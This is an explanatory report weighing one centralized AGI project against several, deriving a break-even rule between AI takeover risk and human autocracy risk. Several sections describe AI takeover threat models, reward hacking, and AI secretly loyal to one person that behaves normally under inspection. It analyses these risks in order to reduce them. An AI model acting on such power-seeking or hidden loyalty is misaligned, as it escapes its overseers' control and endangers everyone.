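# Break-even conditions for trading power-concentration risk against misalignment risk

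## The choice between one AGI project and several

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are competing with one another and with developers in China to build it. Some proposals would reduce this competition by merging the most advanced work into a single project. With no close rivals, that project could go more slowly, which might lower the risk of AI systems escaping human control. But a merger might also raise the risk that the few people in charge use those systems to rule everyone else.

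People have proposed a single AGI project for different reasons. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" so that the United States would reach AGI first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this recommendation as a sign that Americans already think of AI as a race. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) asks what safeguards would be needed if the US government ran the only AGI project, without taking a position on whether that project should exist. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a project that many countries would run together, mainly for safety, while limits on everyone else stayed in force.

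### Misaligned AI and AI takeover

*Extreme power concentration*, an article by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, defines an AI system as misaligned if it does not reliably pursue the goals that its users or makers want it to pursue. A minor example is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test. The extreme case is AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems gain lasting control over the world against the wishes of humans. From here on, "misalignment risk" means only the probability of AI takeover.

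In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales sets out the argument that AI systems might try to take power. Some future systems will choose actions because they serve a goal, either because developers want such systems or because training happens to produce them. Money, computing power and useful technology help with almost any goal, so almost any such system has a reason to acquire them, and usually to acquire more. Developers do not yet know how to ensure that these goals are ones people would endorse. The systems may also be very numerous, better than people in many fields, and already at work inside armies and economies, so an attempt to seize power could succeed. Bales does not think the argument is decisive. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he doubts some of the steps and partly because he expects people to act against the danger.

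AI takeover in this sense means that humans no longer shape the course of civilization, whether by voting, by consultation or, as Bales points out, through the whims of a single dictator. It need not kill anyone, though it could. A would-be dictator therefore loses from AI takeover along with everyone else.

How likely this is depends partly on how capable AI becomes and how fast. Rendall and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which in turn help to build still better ones. This could lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than AGI. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have moved earlier quickly since then, and a few people hold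 that AGI is already here. Speed matters because engineers normally learn from accidents. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that this may not work here, since losing control of AI more powerful than its makers would be irreversible.

### Rule by a few people

AI that does exactly what its owner wants brings a danger of its own, because a small group with a large enough workforce of obedient AI systems would not have to persuade anyone to cooperate. Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders, and workers to produce things and pay taxes, and all of these people can refuse. Large undertakings also depend on people who can refuse. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours, and an enterprise of that size has to persuade its staff that the work is at least acceptable.

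80,000 Hours describes several ways in which such a group could take over a government. Military AI systems might obey a head of state rather than the law. A developer might train systems to be secretly loyal to one person, so that they behave normally under inspection but serve that person at a critical moment. Or someone with a large lead in hacking could seize control of many military systems at once. The new rulers would be hard to remove. Strikes and uprisings work because the economy and the army need people, and they would have little effect if machines did all the work and all the fighting. A dictator's death has often ended the regime, but AI systems could go on enforcing a dead ruler's wishes. And if one regime ruled the whole world, it would have no foreign enemies.

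In this report, "human autocracy" means that one person or a small group gains lasting, unchecked control over the world, probably with the help of AI that obeys them. "Concentration risk" is the probability of this outcome. A coup in a single country does not count. 80,000 Hours points out that no institution today makes all the important decisions, so even a successful coup in a very powerful country could leave its leaders far from controlling the world. This is one reason the probability is so hard to estimate.

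### What centralization means

Centralizing AGI development means that one project, instead of several, trains the most advanced AI systems. Even strict regulation is not centralization if several companies can go on training frontier models, as they could under the rules that AI companies proposed in late 2026. On 30 November, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, suggested independent audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one, and government power to block training. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed common limits that no developer would cross until researchers could understand and monitor AI behavior better, as do Rosario reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits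 on AI development* (2026).

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, objected to Amodei's plan, arguing that large companies can absorb the cost of complying with its rules and startups cannot. If he is right, regulation could unintentionally reduce the number of competitors. A government could also create a single project without nationalizing any company. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the US government might use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over supplies needed for national defense, to direct so much computing power to its own project that no one else could train a frontier model. Whether the law allows this is disputed.

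Designs for a single project differ as well. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the most direct treatment of the question, describes a project that may do only the initial training and safety tests and must share models close to its best with private companies, which adapt and sell them. This design still centralizes the most advanced training, but it is much less of a monopoly than a secret government program that shares nothing. It also covers only the West, so Chinese developers would still compete, whereas a worldwide project would have no lawful rival.

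### Why each risk might change

The argument that a single project would lower misalignment risk is that it would have more time for safety work. Competing companies have a reason to hurry, and safety work is slow. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a commercial "race to the bottom" makes the risks of AI worse. A single Western project would have no Western competitors. It could also pool computing power that is now divided among several companies, which might give it a longer lead over China and so more room to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, the stage Forethought considers crucial. However, China might respond by speeding up, which would remove much of the extra time.

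A single project might raise concentration risk because it would remove the people best placed to stop an abuse. Rival developers have the technical skill to notice that a competitor's systems are secretly loyal to someone, and a commercial reason to say so. They also have to sell their best systems to keep up with one another, which gives many people access to powerful AI. A project without rivals could keep its best systems to itself. Forethought argues that it would probably also be closer to the government, because it would not have to share the president's attention with other companies. This would give the project the state's resources and make the two less able to check each other. Careful rules could limit these risks, but the project's leaders could abandon the rules more easily than a company could stop serving its customers.

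### Three outcomes and one comparison

A simple model of the choice has three outcomes: AI takeover, human autocracy, and shared control, in which power stays spread among many people. A world with shared control need not be happy or fair. Shared control has a value of 1 by definition, and the "loss" from either of the other outcomes is 1 minus that outcome's value.

Human autocracy covers rule by any small group, whether it starts in Washington, Beijing or a company. This complicates the case against a single project. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, one motive for a government-led project is to keep authoritarian states from using AI to dominate the world. A Western project might therefore make autocracy more likely at home and less likely from abroad, and its net effect on concentration risk is the sum of the two changes.

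The three outcomes leave out other important risks. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race to AGI could lead to war between the great powers, and 80,000 Hours notes that terrorists would find it harder to get help with biological weapons if only one developer had the most dangerous capabilities. Both points favor some form of centralization, or at least count against an open race. A full decision would have to include them, but the narrower question is whether the fall in one takeover risk is worth the rise in the other.

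Both options carry both risks. Several competing companies might build misaligned systems because they are rushing, and one of them might pull so far ahead that its leaders could seize power. A single project might also fail to align its AI, since the technical problem is the same however many people work on it. Each option therefore has its own probability of misalignment and its own probability of power concentration. The usual way to compare the options is to multiply the loss from each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. The option with the smaller total, called the expected loss, is better.

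Suppose, as an invented example, that several projects would bring a 10% chance of AI takeover and a 5% chance of human autocracy, while a single project would bring 7% and 9%. Centralization then lowers the risk of takeover by three percentage points and raises the risk of autocracy by four. If the two outcomes are equally bad, several projects are the better choice, because the total chance of disaster is 15% with them and 16% with a single project. If AI takeover is twice as bad as autocracy, its probability counts double, and the single project is better, with a total of 23 against 25. The break-even point is somewhere between equally bad and twice as bad, and a short formula gives its position.

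Advocates on both sides often argue from just one of these numbers. A high risk of AI takeover favors a single project only if centralization would lower that risk. The harm of autocracy isn't enough to rule out a single project either, because autocracy could also come about without one. Forethought judged a single Western project "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. It also said that it had not modelled the comparison, that the expected harm from AI takeover might turn out to be larger, and that its authors put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many others do.

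No experiment can compare a world with one AGI project to a world with several, so every estimate has to rest on indirect evidence. Formal models of races, in which competitors choose how much safety to give up for speed, can show when competition is dangerous, but the size of the effect depends on values that the modeller picks. Arguments like those of Bales and Forethought give reasons to expect a change in one direction but seldom say how large it would be. The historical record of coups, dictators and state-run projects is long, but all of those rulers depended on human soldiers and officials. Tests of AI systems and incidents of misbehaviour involve systems much weaker than any that could take over the world. Experts and forecasters give explicit probabilities, but these measure what people believe and can shift a great deal with the wording of the question. According to 80,000 Hours,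 one survey gave a 50% chance that AI would outdo people at all tasks by 2047, but put the 50% date at 2116 when the question was about automating all occupations.

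## The break-even condition and how to compute it

A little algebra gives the exact break-even point in the invented example above, and the same algebra works for any other set of numbers.

Let a0 be the probability of AI takeover with several projects, and a1 the probability with one. Let h0 and h1 be the probabilities of human autocracy in the same two cases. Shared control has no loss, so each total has only two terms:

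expected loss with several projects = a0 × (loss from AI takeover) + h0 × (loss from autocracy)

expected loss with one project = a1 × (loss from AI takeover) + h1 × (loss from autocracy)

Centralization pays when the second total is smaller than the first. Putting the takeover terms on one side and the autocracy terms on the other gives

(a0 − a1) × (loss from AI takeover) > (h1 − h0) × (loss from autocracy)

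The left side is the expected loss that a single project removes by making AI takeover less likely, and the right side is the expected loss it adds by making autocracy more likely. The difference a0 − a1 is the misalignment reduction, written Δa. The difference h1 − h0 is the added concentration, written Δh. Both are in percentage points. Dividing both sides by the loss from autocracy leaves a single number to describe how bad the outcomes are. That number is the badness ratio r, the loss from AI takeover divided by the loss from autocracy. The rule is then

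r × Δa > Δh

and the break-even point is where the two sides are equal. In the invented example Δa is 3 points and Δh is 4, so break-even comes at r = 4/3. Anyone who thinks AI takeover is more than a third worse than autocracy should prefer the single project on those numbers.

Only the ratio of the losses matters, so nobody has to decide how good the future would be in absolute terms. If shared control is worth 100, autocracy 50 and AI takeover 0, then r is 2. If they are worth 10, 5 and 0, r is still 2. Multiplying the value of every option by a positive constant does not change which option has the highest expected value, a fact that Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) also uses to compare efforts to survive with efforts to make the future good. r can also be below 1, which would mean that autocracy is worse than AI takeover. Davidson thinks this is plausible in *Human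 Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025).

Multiplying the estimated safety benefit by r gives the most concentration risk the project may add, and dividing the estimated concentration risk by r gives the least safety benefit it must deliver. For instance, a secretive government program that would add 6 points of autocracy risk has to remove at least 6 points of takeover risk when r is 1, and at least 2 points when r is 3.

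Advocates usually can't choose between the two options outright and can only make a merger slightly more or less likely. The rule stays the same, because raising the chance of a single project by one percentage point produces a hundredth of Δa and a hundredth of Δh, so their ratio doesn't change.

### When the signs settle the question

A trade-off exists only if Δa and Δh are both positive. If a single project would make AI takeover less likely without making autocracy more likely, it is better at every value of r.

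If a proposal makes autocracy more likely without reducing the risk of AI takeover, no value of r can justify it. The reduction in takeover risk is multiplied by r, so a larger r adds nothing if the risk is unchanged and counts further against the proposal if the risk rises. This holds even if AI takeover would be vastly worse than any dictator.

Forethought comes close to this position in its note on a single Western project. Its best guess, though it was very unsure, was that centralizing would not significantly reduce the risk of AI takeover, partly because of China's likely response and partly because competition also encourages some safety work. Rival companies publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. A merger would remove these incentives along with the incentive to rush. Regulation could also slow a race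 between several Western projects, which would lower a0 and leave less for a merger to improve.

The trade can also run in reverse, with a single project making autocracy less likely and AI takeover more likely. For example, a Western project might keep a foreign regime from ruling the world, but only by racing harder against it. If the project lowered the risk of autocracy by 3 percentage points and raised the risk of AI takeover by 2, it would be worthwhile only if r were below 1.5. In that case, the people most afraid of misaligned AI should oppose the merger.

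Δa and Δh are total differences between the two options, so they must already include any effect that one kind of takeover has on the chance of the other.

### Autocracy in the worlds without AI takeover

AI takeover and human autocracy cannot both be the final outcome, because only one party can have lasting control over the world. A dictator whose AI systems eventually push him aside counts under AI takeover. Autocracy can therefore happen only in the worlds where AI takeover does not, and its probability is

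h = (1 − a) × c

where c is the conditional concentration risk, the probability of autocracy given that no AI takeover happens. If the chance of AI takeover is 20% and c is 5%, the chance of autocracy is 80% of 5%, or 4%.

This arithmetic holds whatever causes either outcome, but the nature of the technology gives a further reason to estimate c instead of h. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that people can carry out a long plan to seize power with AI, such as setting up a totalitarian dictatorship, only if the AI reliably does what they want. The likelihood of autocracy therefore depends partly on whether anyone can make powerful AI obey, and estimating c separates these two questions.

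Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that alignment comes in degrees. A system might obey well enough for one catastrophic misuse and still be dangerous to its owner, so some technical progress could increase the risk from human misuse without much reducing the risk of AI takeover. They also see room for research that lowers one risk without raising the other, such as building systems whose goals are limited in time and scope. The formula holds in all these cases, but c may change when a does.

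Substituting (1 − a) × c for h in the two totals, and measuring losses in units of the loss from autocracy, gives this condition for break-even:

r × a0 + (1 − a0) × c0 = r × a1 + (1 − a1) × c1

Solving for c1, the conditional concentration risk with a single project, gives

break-even c1 = [r × (a0 − a1) + (1 − a0) × c0] / (1 − a1)

A single project is the better choice if its actual c1 is below this value.

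### A worked example

Let the chance of AI takeover be 20% with several projects and 15% with one, and let c0 be 5%. These numbers keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates. A single project lowers the chance of takeover by 5 percentage points. With several projects, the chance of autocracy is 4% and the chance of shared control is the remaining 76%. The table gives the break-even values for a single project at four badness ratios.

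| Badness ratio r | Most Δh allowed (points) | Break-even h1 | Break-even c1 | Chance of shared control at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (AI takeover half as bad as autocracy) | 2.5 | 6.5% | 7.6% | 78.5% |
| 1 (equally bad) | 5 | 9% | 10.6% | 76% |
| 2 (AI takeover twice as bad) | 10 | 14% | 16.5% | 71% |
| 10 (AI takeover ten times as bad) | 50 | 54% | 63.5% | 31% |

If autocracy and AI takeover are equally bad, the single project breaks even when it roughly doubles the conditional risk of autocracy, from 5% to 10.6%. If AI takeover is twice as bad as autocracy, the project breaks even when it slightly more than triples that risk. If AI takeover is half as bad, the project breaks even when it raises the risk by about half.

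The bottom row is a useful check on the casual claim that AI takeover is ten times worse than dictatorship. Anyone who makes that claim should be willing to raise the chance of permanent world dictatorship from 4% to 54% in order to cut the chance of AI takeover from 20% to 15%. If AI takeover loses everything, r = 10 means that a world under a dictator keeps 90% of the value of shared control, and some people will find the trade reasonable on that view. Anyone who finds it absurd probably has an r well below 10.

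Above r = 16.2, the break-even c1 in this example is more than 100%, so a single project would be the better choice even if it made autocracy certain in every world without AI takeover.

The conditional figure c1 and the unconditional figure h1 are easy to confuse. At r = 1, the break-even c1 is 10.6% and the break-even h1 is 9%. Using 10.6% as the limit for h1 would allow the project to add 6.6 points of autocracy risk instead of 5, about a third too much.

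Lowering the chance of AI takeover also slightly raises the risk of autocracy, even if the project's politics don't change. If c stays at 5% and the chance of AI takeover falls from 20% to 15%, the chance of autocracy rises from 4% to 4.25%, because humans are more likely to remain in charge and one of them could then take over. This 0.25-point increase is part of Δh and counts toward the limit of 5 points. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that preventing some catastrophes changes the mix of those that remain possible, and recommends comparing interventions by total risk.

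### The ceiling on the misalignment reduction

A project cannot remove more AI takeover risk than there was at the start, so Δa is at most a0, and the most concentration risk any project could justify is r × a0. If the starting risk is 20% and r = 1, the limit is 20 percentage points. If the starting risk is 2%, the limit is 2 points, or 4 for someone who thinks AI takeover is twice as bad as autocracy (r = 2).

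These limits assume that the project removes the risk completely, which no one expects. Δa is more naturally treated as a share of a0. The project in the worked example removes a quarter of the risk. If it removed a quarter of a 4% risk, Δa would be 1 point, and at r = 1 the project could add only 1 point of autocracy risk. A modest loosening of its safeguards would add that much.

This partly explains why people can agree about what a merger does to safety work, the danger of dictators, and how bad each outcome would be, yet still reach opposite conclusions. Forethought puts the chance of a misalignment catastrophe below 10%. With that estimate and r = 1, even a perfectly effective project could not justify 10 points of added autocracy risk. For someone who puts the chance at 50%, the limit on added autocracy risk is at least five times as high.

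Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* contains a similar calculation. It assumes a 20% chance that humanity does not survive, and that the future is only 10% as good as the best feasible one if humanity does survive. Eliminating the risk of not surviving would then be worth 2% of the best feasible future (20% × 10%). The expected loss from surviving futures falling short of the best is 72% (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much. The benefit of reducing a risk cannot exceed the size of the risk multiplied by the value of what it threatens.

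### When preventing AI takeover alone does harm

Lowering the chance of AI takeover can raise the expected loss. Let a be the chance of AI takeover, c the chance of autocracy if there is no takeover, and r the loss from takeover in units of the loss from autocracy. In those units, the expected loss is r × a + (1 − a) × c. Reducing a by one percentage point while c stays fixed removes r hundredths of a unit of loss from takeover and adds c hundredths from autocracy. If r is smaller than c, the expected loss rises.

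Suppose AI takeover is half as bad as autocracy (r = 0.5), and autocracy has a 60% chance of occurring if humans keep control of AI (c = 60%). With a 20% chance of AI takeover, the expected loss is 0.10 + 0.48 = 0.580. With a 15% chance, it is 0.075 + 0.51 = 0.585. The five-point reduction therefore slightly increases the expected loss, and a single project that achieved it would break even only if it also lowered c to about 59.4%.

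The break-even condition can be rearranged to show how much of the benefit this effect removes. Centralization pays when

(r − c0) × Δa > (1 − a1) × (c1 − c0)

The left side is the gain from preventing AI takeovers, minus the harm from autocracies that arise in some of the worlds saved. The right side is the harm from making autocracy more likely in all the worlds where AI does not take over. In the worked example c0 is only 5%, so the subtraction hardly matters unless r is also very small. AI takeover would have to be less than a twentieth as bad as autocracy before preventing it became harmful. Davidson thinks r might be below 1, but that would not make preventing takeover harmful unless autocracy were also very likely.

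*The Basic Case for Better Futures* makes the same assumption. It models the value of the future as roughly S × F, where S is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century and F is the expected value of the future if that loss is avoided. Forethought assumes that F is positive, so raising S is good. The equivalent assumption here is that r is above c, meaning that an average world without AI takeover is better than an average world with it.

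Averages may be the wrong thing to compare, though. In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter argued that the case for solving alignment depends on how the average world with human-controlled AGI compares with the average AI-controlled world. Another replied that the relevant worlds are those where people only just solved alignment and those where they only just failed. A nearly aligned AI is more likely to have kept some human values, so the takeovers that extra safety work prevents may be milder than most. If they were only 60% as bad as the average takeover, an r of 2 would fall to 1.2, and the limit on Δh in the worked example from 10 points to 6.

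*The Basic Case for Better Futures* gives a reason to expect a similar discount on the other side, in the quality of the worlds saved. Its example has two equally likely states of the world, a well-run one with a 2% risk of existential catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best feasible one, and a badly run one with a 38% risk and a future worth only 1%. On average the future is worth 10%. But a prevented catastrophe would probably have happened in the badly run world, so the expected value of the future after a successful rescue is only 1.9%. Similarly, a world that narrowly avoids AI takeover may have weak institutions, and so a high chance of autocracy. In that case c would go up as a went down, even if the single project had done nothing to concentrate power.

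Forethought notes an opposing argument. If very capable AI turns out to need little computing power, AI takeover is more likely, but the future people could build by avoiding it is also better. On balance, Forethought finds the pessimistic argument stronger but calls the matter debatable.

### Adding the other effects

A single project would have effects beyond the two takeover risks. It might make it harder for terrorists or criminals to get dangerous AI, delay the benefits of AI in medicine and industry, or affect which country leads. The rule can include these effects if they are converted into the same units as its other terms.

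One unit for measuring risk is a percentage point of the probability of AI takeover. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* applies it to AI systems that could triple the speed of AI research. The article's guess is that if developers took basically no precautions, these systems would pose risks "roughly as bad as 0.25% of AI takeover". A person who agreed would be indifferent between those risks and a 0.25% chance of AI takeover.

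Let e be the net benefit of all the other effects of a single project, expressed in these points, and negative if they do more harm than good. The rule becomes

r × (Δa + e) > Δh

On a graph of Δh against Δa, the break-even line keeps the same slope and moves up by r × e, or down if e is negative. In the worked example at r = 2, other benefits worth 1 point of AI takeover risk would raise the maximum allowed Δh from 10 points to 12. Other harms worth 2 points would lower it to 6, and harms worth 5 points would cancel the whole safety benefit. A large enough positive e can also justify a project that does nothing about AI takeover.

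Misuse by outsiders is probably the easiest of these effects to quantify. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes expected harm as the common measure for misuse risks. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, it builds scenarios that separate the harm AI adds from the harm that would happen without it. Running the same scenarios for several projects and for a single project would give the difference needed to compute e. Forethought expects a merger to help somewhat, because a single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection, making its models harder for most thieves to steal. But a very large project would have more staff and buildings to protect, and might attract earlier and more serious attacks. Forethought doubts that a merger would do much to stop China, which has the resources and motive to keep trying.

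Delay is harder to classify. A slower project would postpone the benefits of AI, but the extra time also accounts for much of the reduction in a1, so delay counts as both a loss in e and a benefit in Δa. Forethought is unsure whether a merger would slow the work, because pooled computing power would speed it up while bureaucracy and less innovation would hold it back. Forethought is more confident that a merger would leave fewer people with access to advanced AI.

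Small harms of this kind can matter a lot because they fall on the most likely outcome. Suppose AI takeover loses all the value of shared control and autocracy loses half, so that r is 2. Suppose also that limited access makes shared control 2% less valuable after a merger. In the worked example, where shared control has a probability of roughly three in four, this reduces the largest allowable Δh from 10 points to about 7.

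Much of the risk from a rival state winning the race is already in the formula. If the rival's leaders would end up ruling the world permanently, that is human autocracy and belongs in h. If the rival would build misaligned AI, that belongs in a. Only the remaining outcomes belong in e, such as a world where power stays spread among many people but one government has more influence than others would like. Counting a Chinese victory again on top of its share of h would make a single Western project look better than it is.

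### What the rule assumes

The rule treats the decision as a single, permanent choice between two arrangements. A government can also wait, and it may be easier to merge several projects later than to break up one that already controls most of the computing power. Forethought's worry that a powerful single project would ignore its checks and balances is another reason to expect that breaking it up would be hard. Waiting is useful if people will learn more in the meantime. Suppose r = 1 and a merger would add 5 points of autocracy risk and is equally likely to remove 10 points of takeover risk or none. On average it removes 5, which is break-even. If a year of waiting would reveal which is true, a government could merge only if the merger would remove 10 points. It would then gain 5 points half of the time, or 2.5 on average, whereas deciding today gains nothing on average. The advantage disappears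 if the year of racing adds more than 2.5 points of risk, or if the merger comes too late to provide a pause when it is needed.

The rule also gives each outcome one fixed value, but some autocracies would be much worse than others, partly because of how many people rule. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models how the value of the future changes with the number of people who hold power. In one of its models, which allows for rulers who want to destroy value, adding powerholders helps up to a point. The paper concludes that coups by small groups are especially important to prevent, compared with more diffuse concentration such as rising wealth inequality. A single dictator and a committee of several hundred officials should therefore probably have different losses, and a merger and a race might not produce these two kinds of autocracy in the same proportions. If autocracy after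 a merger were 20% worse than autocracy after a race, the largest Δh allowed in the worked example at r = 1 would fall from 5 points to 3.5.

People who are unsure how bad the outcomes are should average each outcome's possible losses before taking the ratio. Someone might be certain that AI takeover loses all the value of shared control, but think autocracy is equally likely to lose a tenth of it or all of it. The ratio of the takeover loss to the autocracy loss is then either 10 or 1, and the average of those is 5.5. But the average loss from autocracy is 0.55, so the ratio to use in the formula is 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Averaging the ratios would give far too much weight to the case in which autocracy is nearly harmless.

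Finally, the rule is risk-neutral: it treats a 10% chance of losing everything as equal to a certain loss of a tenth. Many people are more cautious than this. With only three possible outcomes, the rule keeps the same form under ordinary risk aversion, but r changes because the worst outcome gets extra weight. If autocracy is worth 0.5 and AI takeover 0, r is 2. A cautious person who judges outcomes by the square root of their value would have an r of about 3.4, and would allow 17 points of added autocracy risk in the worked example instead of 10. If autocracy is the worse outcome, caution lowers r instead.

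*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows how strongly such attitudes can matter. It models a benevolent planner deciding whether to accept transformative AI, which would speed up economic growth but might be misaligned and cause extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If it loses value slowly enough that wellbeing can grow without limit, the planner tolerates a much larger risk. If it loses value somewhat faster, the planner accepts immediate extinction only at a probability of about 0.0028% or less. That threshold applies to a tradeoff between extinction and growth, so it can't be used directly for a choice between extinction and dictatorship. But the same attitude would probably raise r for anyone who expects to be alive and fed under a dictator and dead after an AI takeover, since it makes bare survival worth most of what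 a rich future is worth.

Some people would reject any such trade once the risk of power concentration passes a certain level. A legislature might decide that no project may raise the chance of permanent dictatorship above 10%, whatever it does for safety. In the worked example, that limit makes no difference at r = 1, where the break-even h1 is 9%. At r = 2 the break-even h1 is 14%, so the legislature would reject projects with h1 between 10% and 14% that the expected-loss rule accepts.

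## When one takeover risk changes the other

Estimating the two risks separately leaves out how attempts at human autocracy might affect the chance of AI takeover. They could lower it if a dictator ends the race to build AI, or raise it if a would-be dictator hands an army to AI systems he doesn't understand.

An exchange on the forum LessWrong in 2025 contains most of the arguments. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) had already examined how a small group could use AI to seize power over a country. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought (AXRP podcast, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, 2025), announced the study in a post also titled *AI-enabled coups*, where he described the danger as comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected.

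### The "one tenth as bad" exchange

Davidson wrote that the case for working on coup risk is strong even if human takeover is a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people work on it. An extra researcher usually achieves more on a neglected problem. If that researcher could remove ten times as many percentage points of coup risk as of AI takeover risk, the lower stakes would be offset. The figure of a tenth was a concession, and in *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leans towards thinking human takeover is worse.

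One commenter replied that the logic doesn't work. If a race causes most of the risk of AI takeover and a human takeover ends the race, then human takeovers prevent AI takeovers. If a human takeover loses 10% of the value of the future and an AI takeover loses nearly all of it, then anyone who puts the chance of AI takeover above 10% should welcome a higher chance of human takeover. On this view, the neglect of coup prevention would be no reason to work on it, since more effort would only do more harm.

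The 10% figure assumes, as the commenter stated in a footnote, that added human takeovers replace AI takeovers and worlds without any takeover in proportion to how likely each is. If the chance of AI takeover is 15%, then out of every 100 added human takeovers, 15 replace an AI takeover and 85 replace a world in which power would have stayed spread among many people. If the loss from a human takeover is 1 and the loss from an AI takeover is 10, the added takeovers cause a loss of 100 and prevent a loss of 150. At a 10% chance of AI takeover, they prevent a loss of exactly 100 and so break even.

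### The pre-emption term

A single number, the pre-emption term φ, can represent this effect in the break-even rule. It is the number of points of AI takeover risk that each added point of human autocracy removes, and it is negative if attempts at autocracy make AI takeover likelier. Let "direct Δa" be the AI takeover risk that a single project removes in other ways, such as by allowing more time for safety work. The total reduction is then

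Δa = direct Δa + φ × Δh

Putting this into r × Δa > Δh and moving the φ term to the right gives

r × (direct Δa) > Δh × (1 − r × φ)

Each added point of autocracy risk adds 1 to the expected loss, but it also removes φ points of AI takeover risk, each of which counts for r. The net change is therefore 1 − rφ, which is zero when φ = 1/r. If φ is larger, extra autocracy risk lowers the expected loss, and a merger could be worthwhile even if its only safety benefit came from making a dictator more likely.

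For r = 10 the threshold is 0.1. The commenter assumes φ roughly equals the chance of AI takeover, which gives the 10% figure. For r = 2 the chance of AI takeover would have to be above 50%. For r below 1 the threshold is above 1, and φ can't plausibly be that high, because one added point of autocracy cannot replace more than one point of AI takeover. Anyone who shares Davidson's leaning can therefore reject the objection without estimating φ.

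For a merger, the relevant chance of AI takeover is the one that remains after the project's direct safety benefit. In the worked example, the chance of takeover is 20% with several projects and 15% with one, so φ is about 0.15 on the commenter's assumption.

Suppose instead that attempts at autocracy make AI takeover more likely, with φ = −0.2, r = 2 and a direct Δa of 5 points. Without the pre-emption term, the project could add up to 10 points of autocracy risk. With it, 1 − rφ is 1.4, and the limit falls to 10/1.4, or about 7 points. At that limit, the attempts at autocracy add back 1.4 points of AI takeover risk, so the total Δa is 3.6 points.

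The table gives the most concentration risk that the project may add, in points, if its direct Δa is 5.

| Badness ratio r | φ = −0.2 | φ = 0 | φ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 5 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 10 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 16.7 | 50 | no limit |

Because r multiplies φ, the pre-emption term hardly matters to people who think AI takeover is the milder outcome, but matters a great deal to those who think AI takeover is ten times worse. For the latter group, a modest change in φ can determine whether the limit is about 17 points or there is no limit.

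### Whether coups replace AI takeovers

In reply to the objection, Lukas Finnveden, a co-author of the study and a research analyst at Redwood Research, agreed that much less risk of AI takeover would remain after a successful coup, partly because the coup would end the race inside that country. The coup would also be evidence that alignment is working, because an AI capable of taking over a country would have done so on someone's instructions and then handed that person the power. But AI that obedient would probably not have taken over anyway, so Finnveden concluded that human takeovers mostly replace worlds in which nobody would have taken over.

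A coup can lower the risk of AI takeover, but it can also reveal that the risk was already low. As an invented example, suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. AI systems are obedient in one, where the chance of AI takeover is 2%, and disobedient in the other, where it is 28%. The overall chance is therefore 15%. A dictator can succeed only where AI is obedient, and his rule removes the remaining risk. An observer who sees the coup will lower the estimate of AI takeover from 15% to zero. But the risk in that world was only 2% before the coup, so the coup removed 2 points and φ is 0.02 instead of 0.15. Even at r = 10, a φ of 0.02 raises the limit on added concentration only from 50 points to 62.5.

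Another participant doubted that the remaining risk would be much lower. Almost nobody wants a small group to seize power, and developers and governments could take practical steps to prevent it, some of which would also make AI takeover less likely. If a coup in the United States is possible, people have failed to take those steps and have probably neglected basic alignment work too. On this view, coups happen mostly in worlds where the danger from AI is high, and it stays high after the coup.

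These two arguments describe opposite kinds of world, but both give a small φ. φ is the number of AI takeovers that coups prevent, minus the number they cause, divided by the number of lasting autocracies. If AI would take over in 2 of 100 worlds without a coup and in none of them after one, φ is 0.02. If it would take over in 40 without a coup and in 35 after one, coups prevent 5 takeovers and leave 65 lasting autocracies, so φ is about 0.08. φ is large only if the risk of AI takeover is high before the coup and low after it. That could happen if racing caused nearly all the risk and the new ruler stopped the race. The participant who raised the point about neglected precautions doubted that many people would seize power to stop a race.

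The same participant expected reckless competition between countries to continue after a coup. Finnveden replied that AI must already be very capable by the time anyone can use it to overthrow a government. If the country where this happens has a big lead, its new rulers would soon be strong enough to end the international race too, and they would probably be willing to, since they were willing to seize power at home. He accepted that the argument fails if the race between countries is very close.

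Merging Western companies into a single project would already end the race among them. The direct Δa includes that benefit, so a coup inside the project could not provide it again and could end only the race with China. A coup inside a worldwide project would have even less to pre-empt. The pre-emption argument is therefore weaker for centralization than for coups in general.

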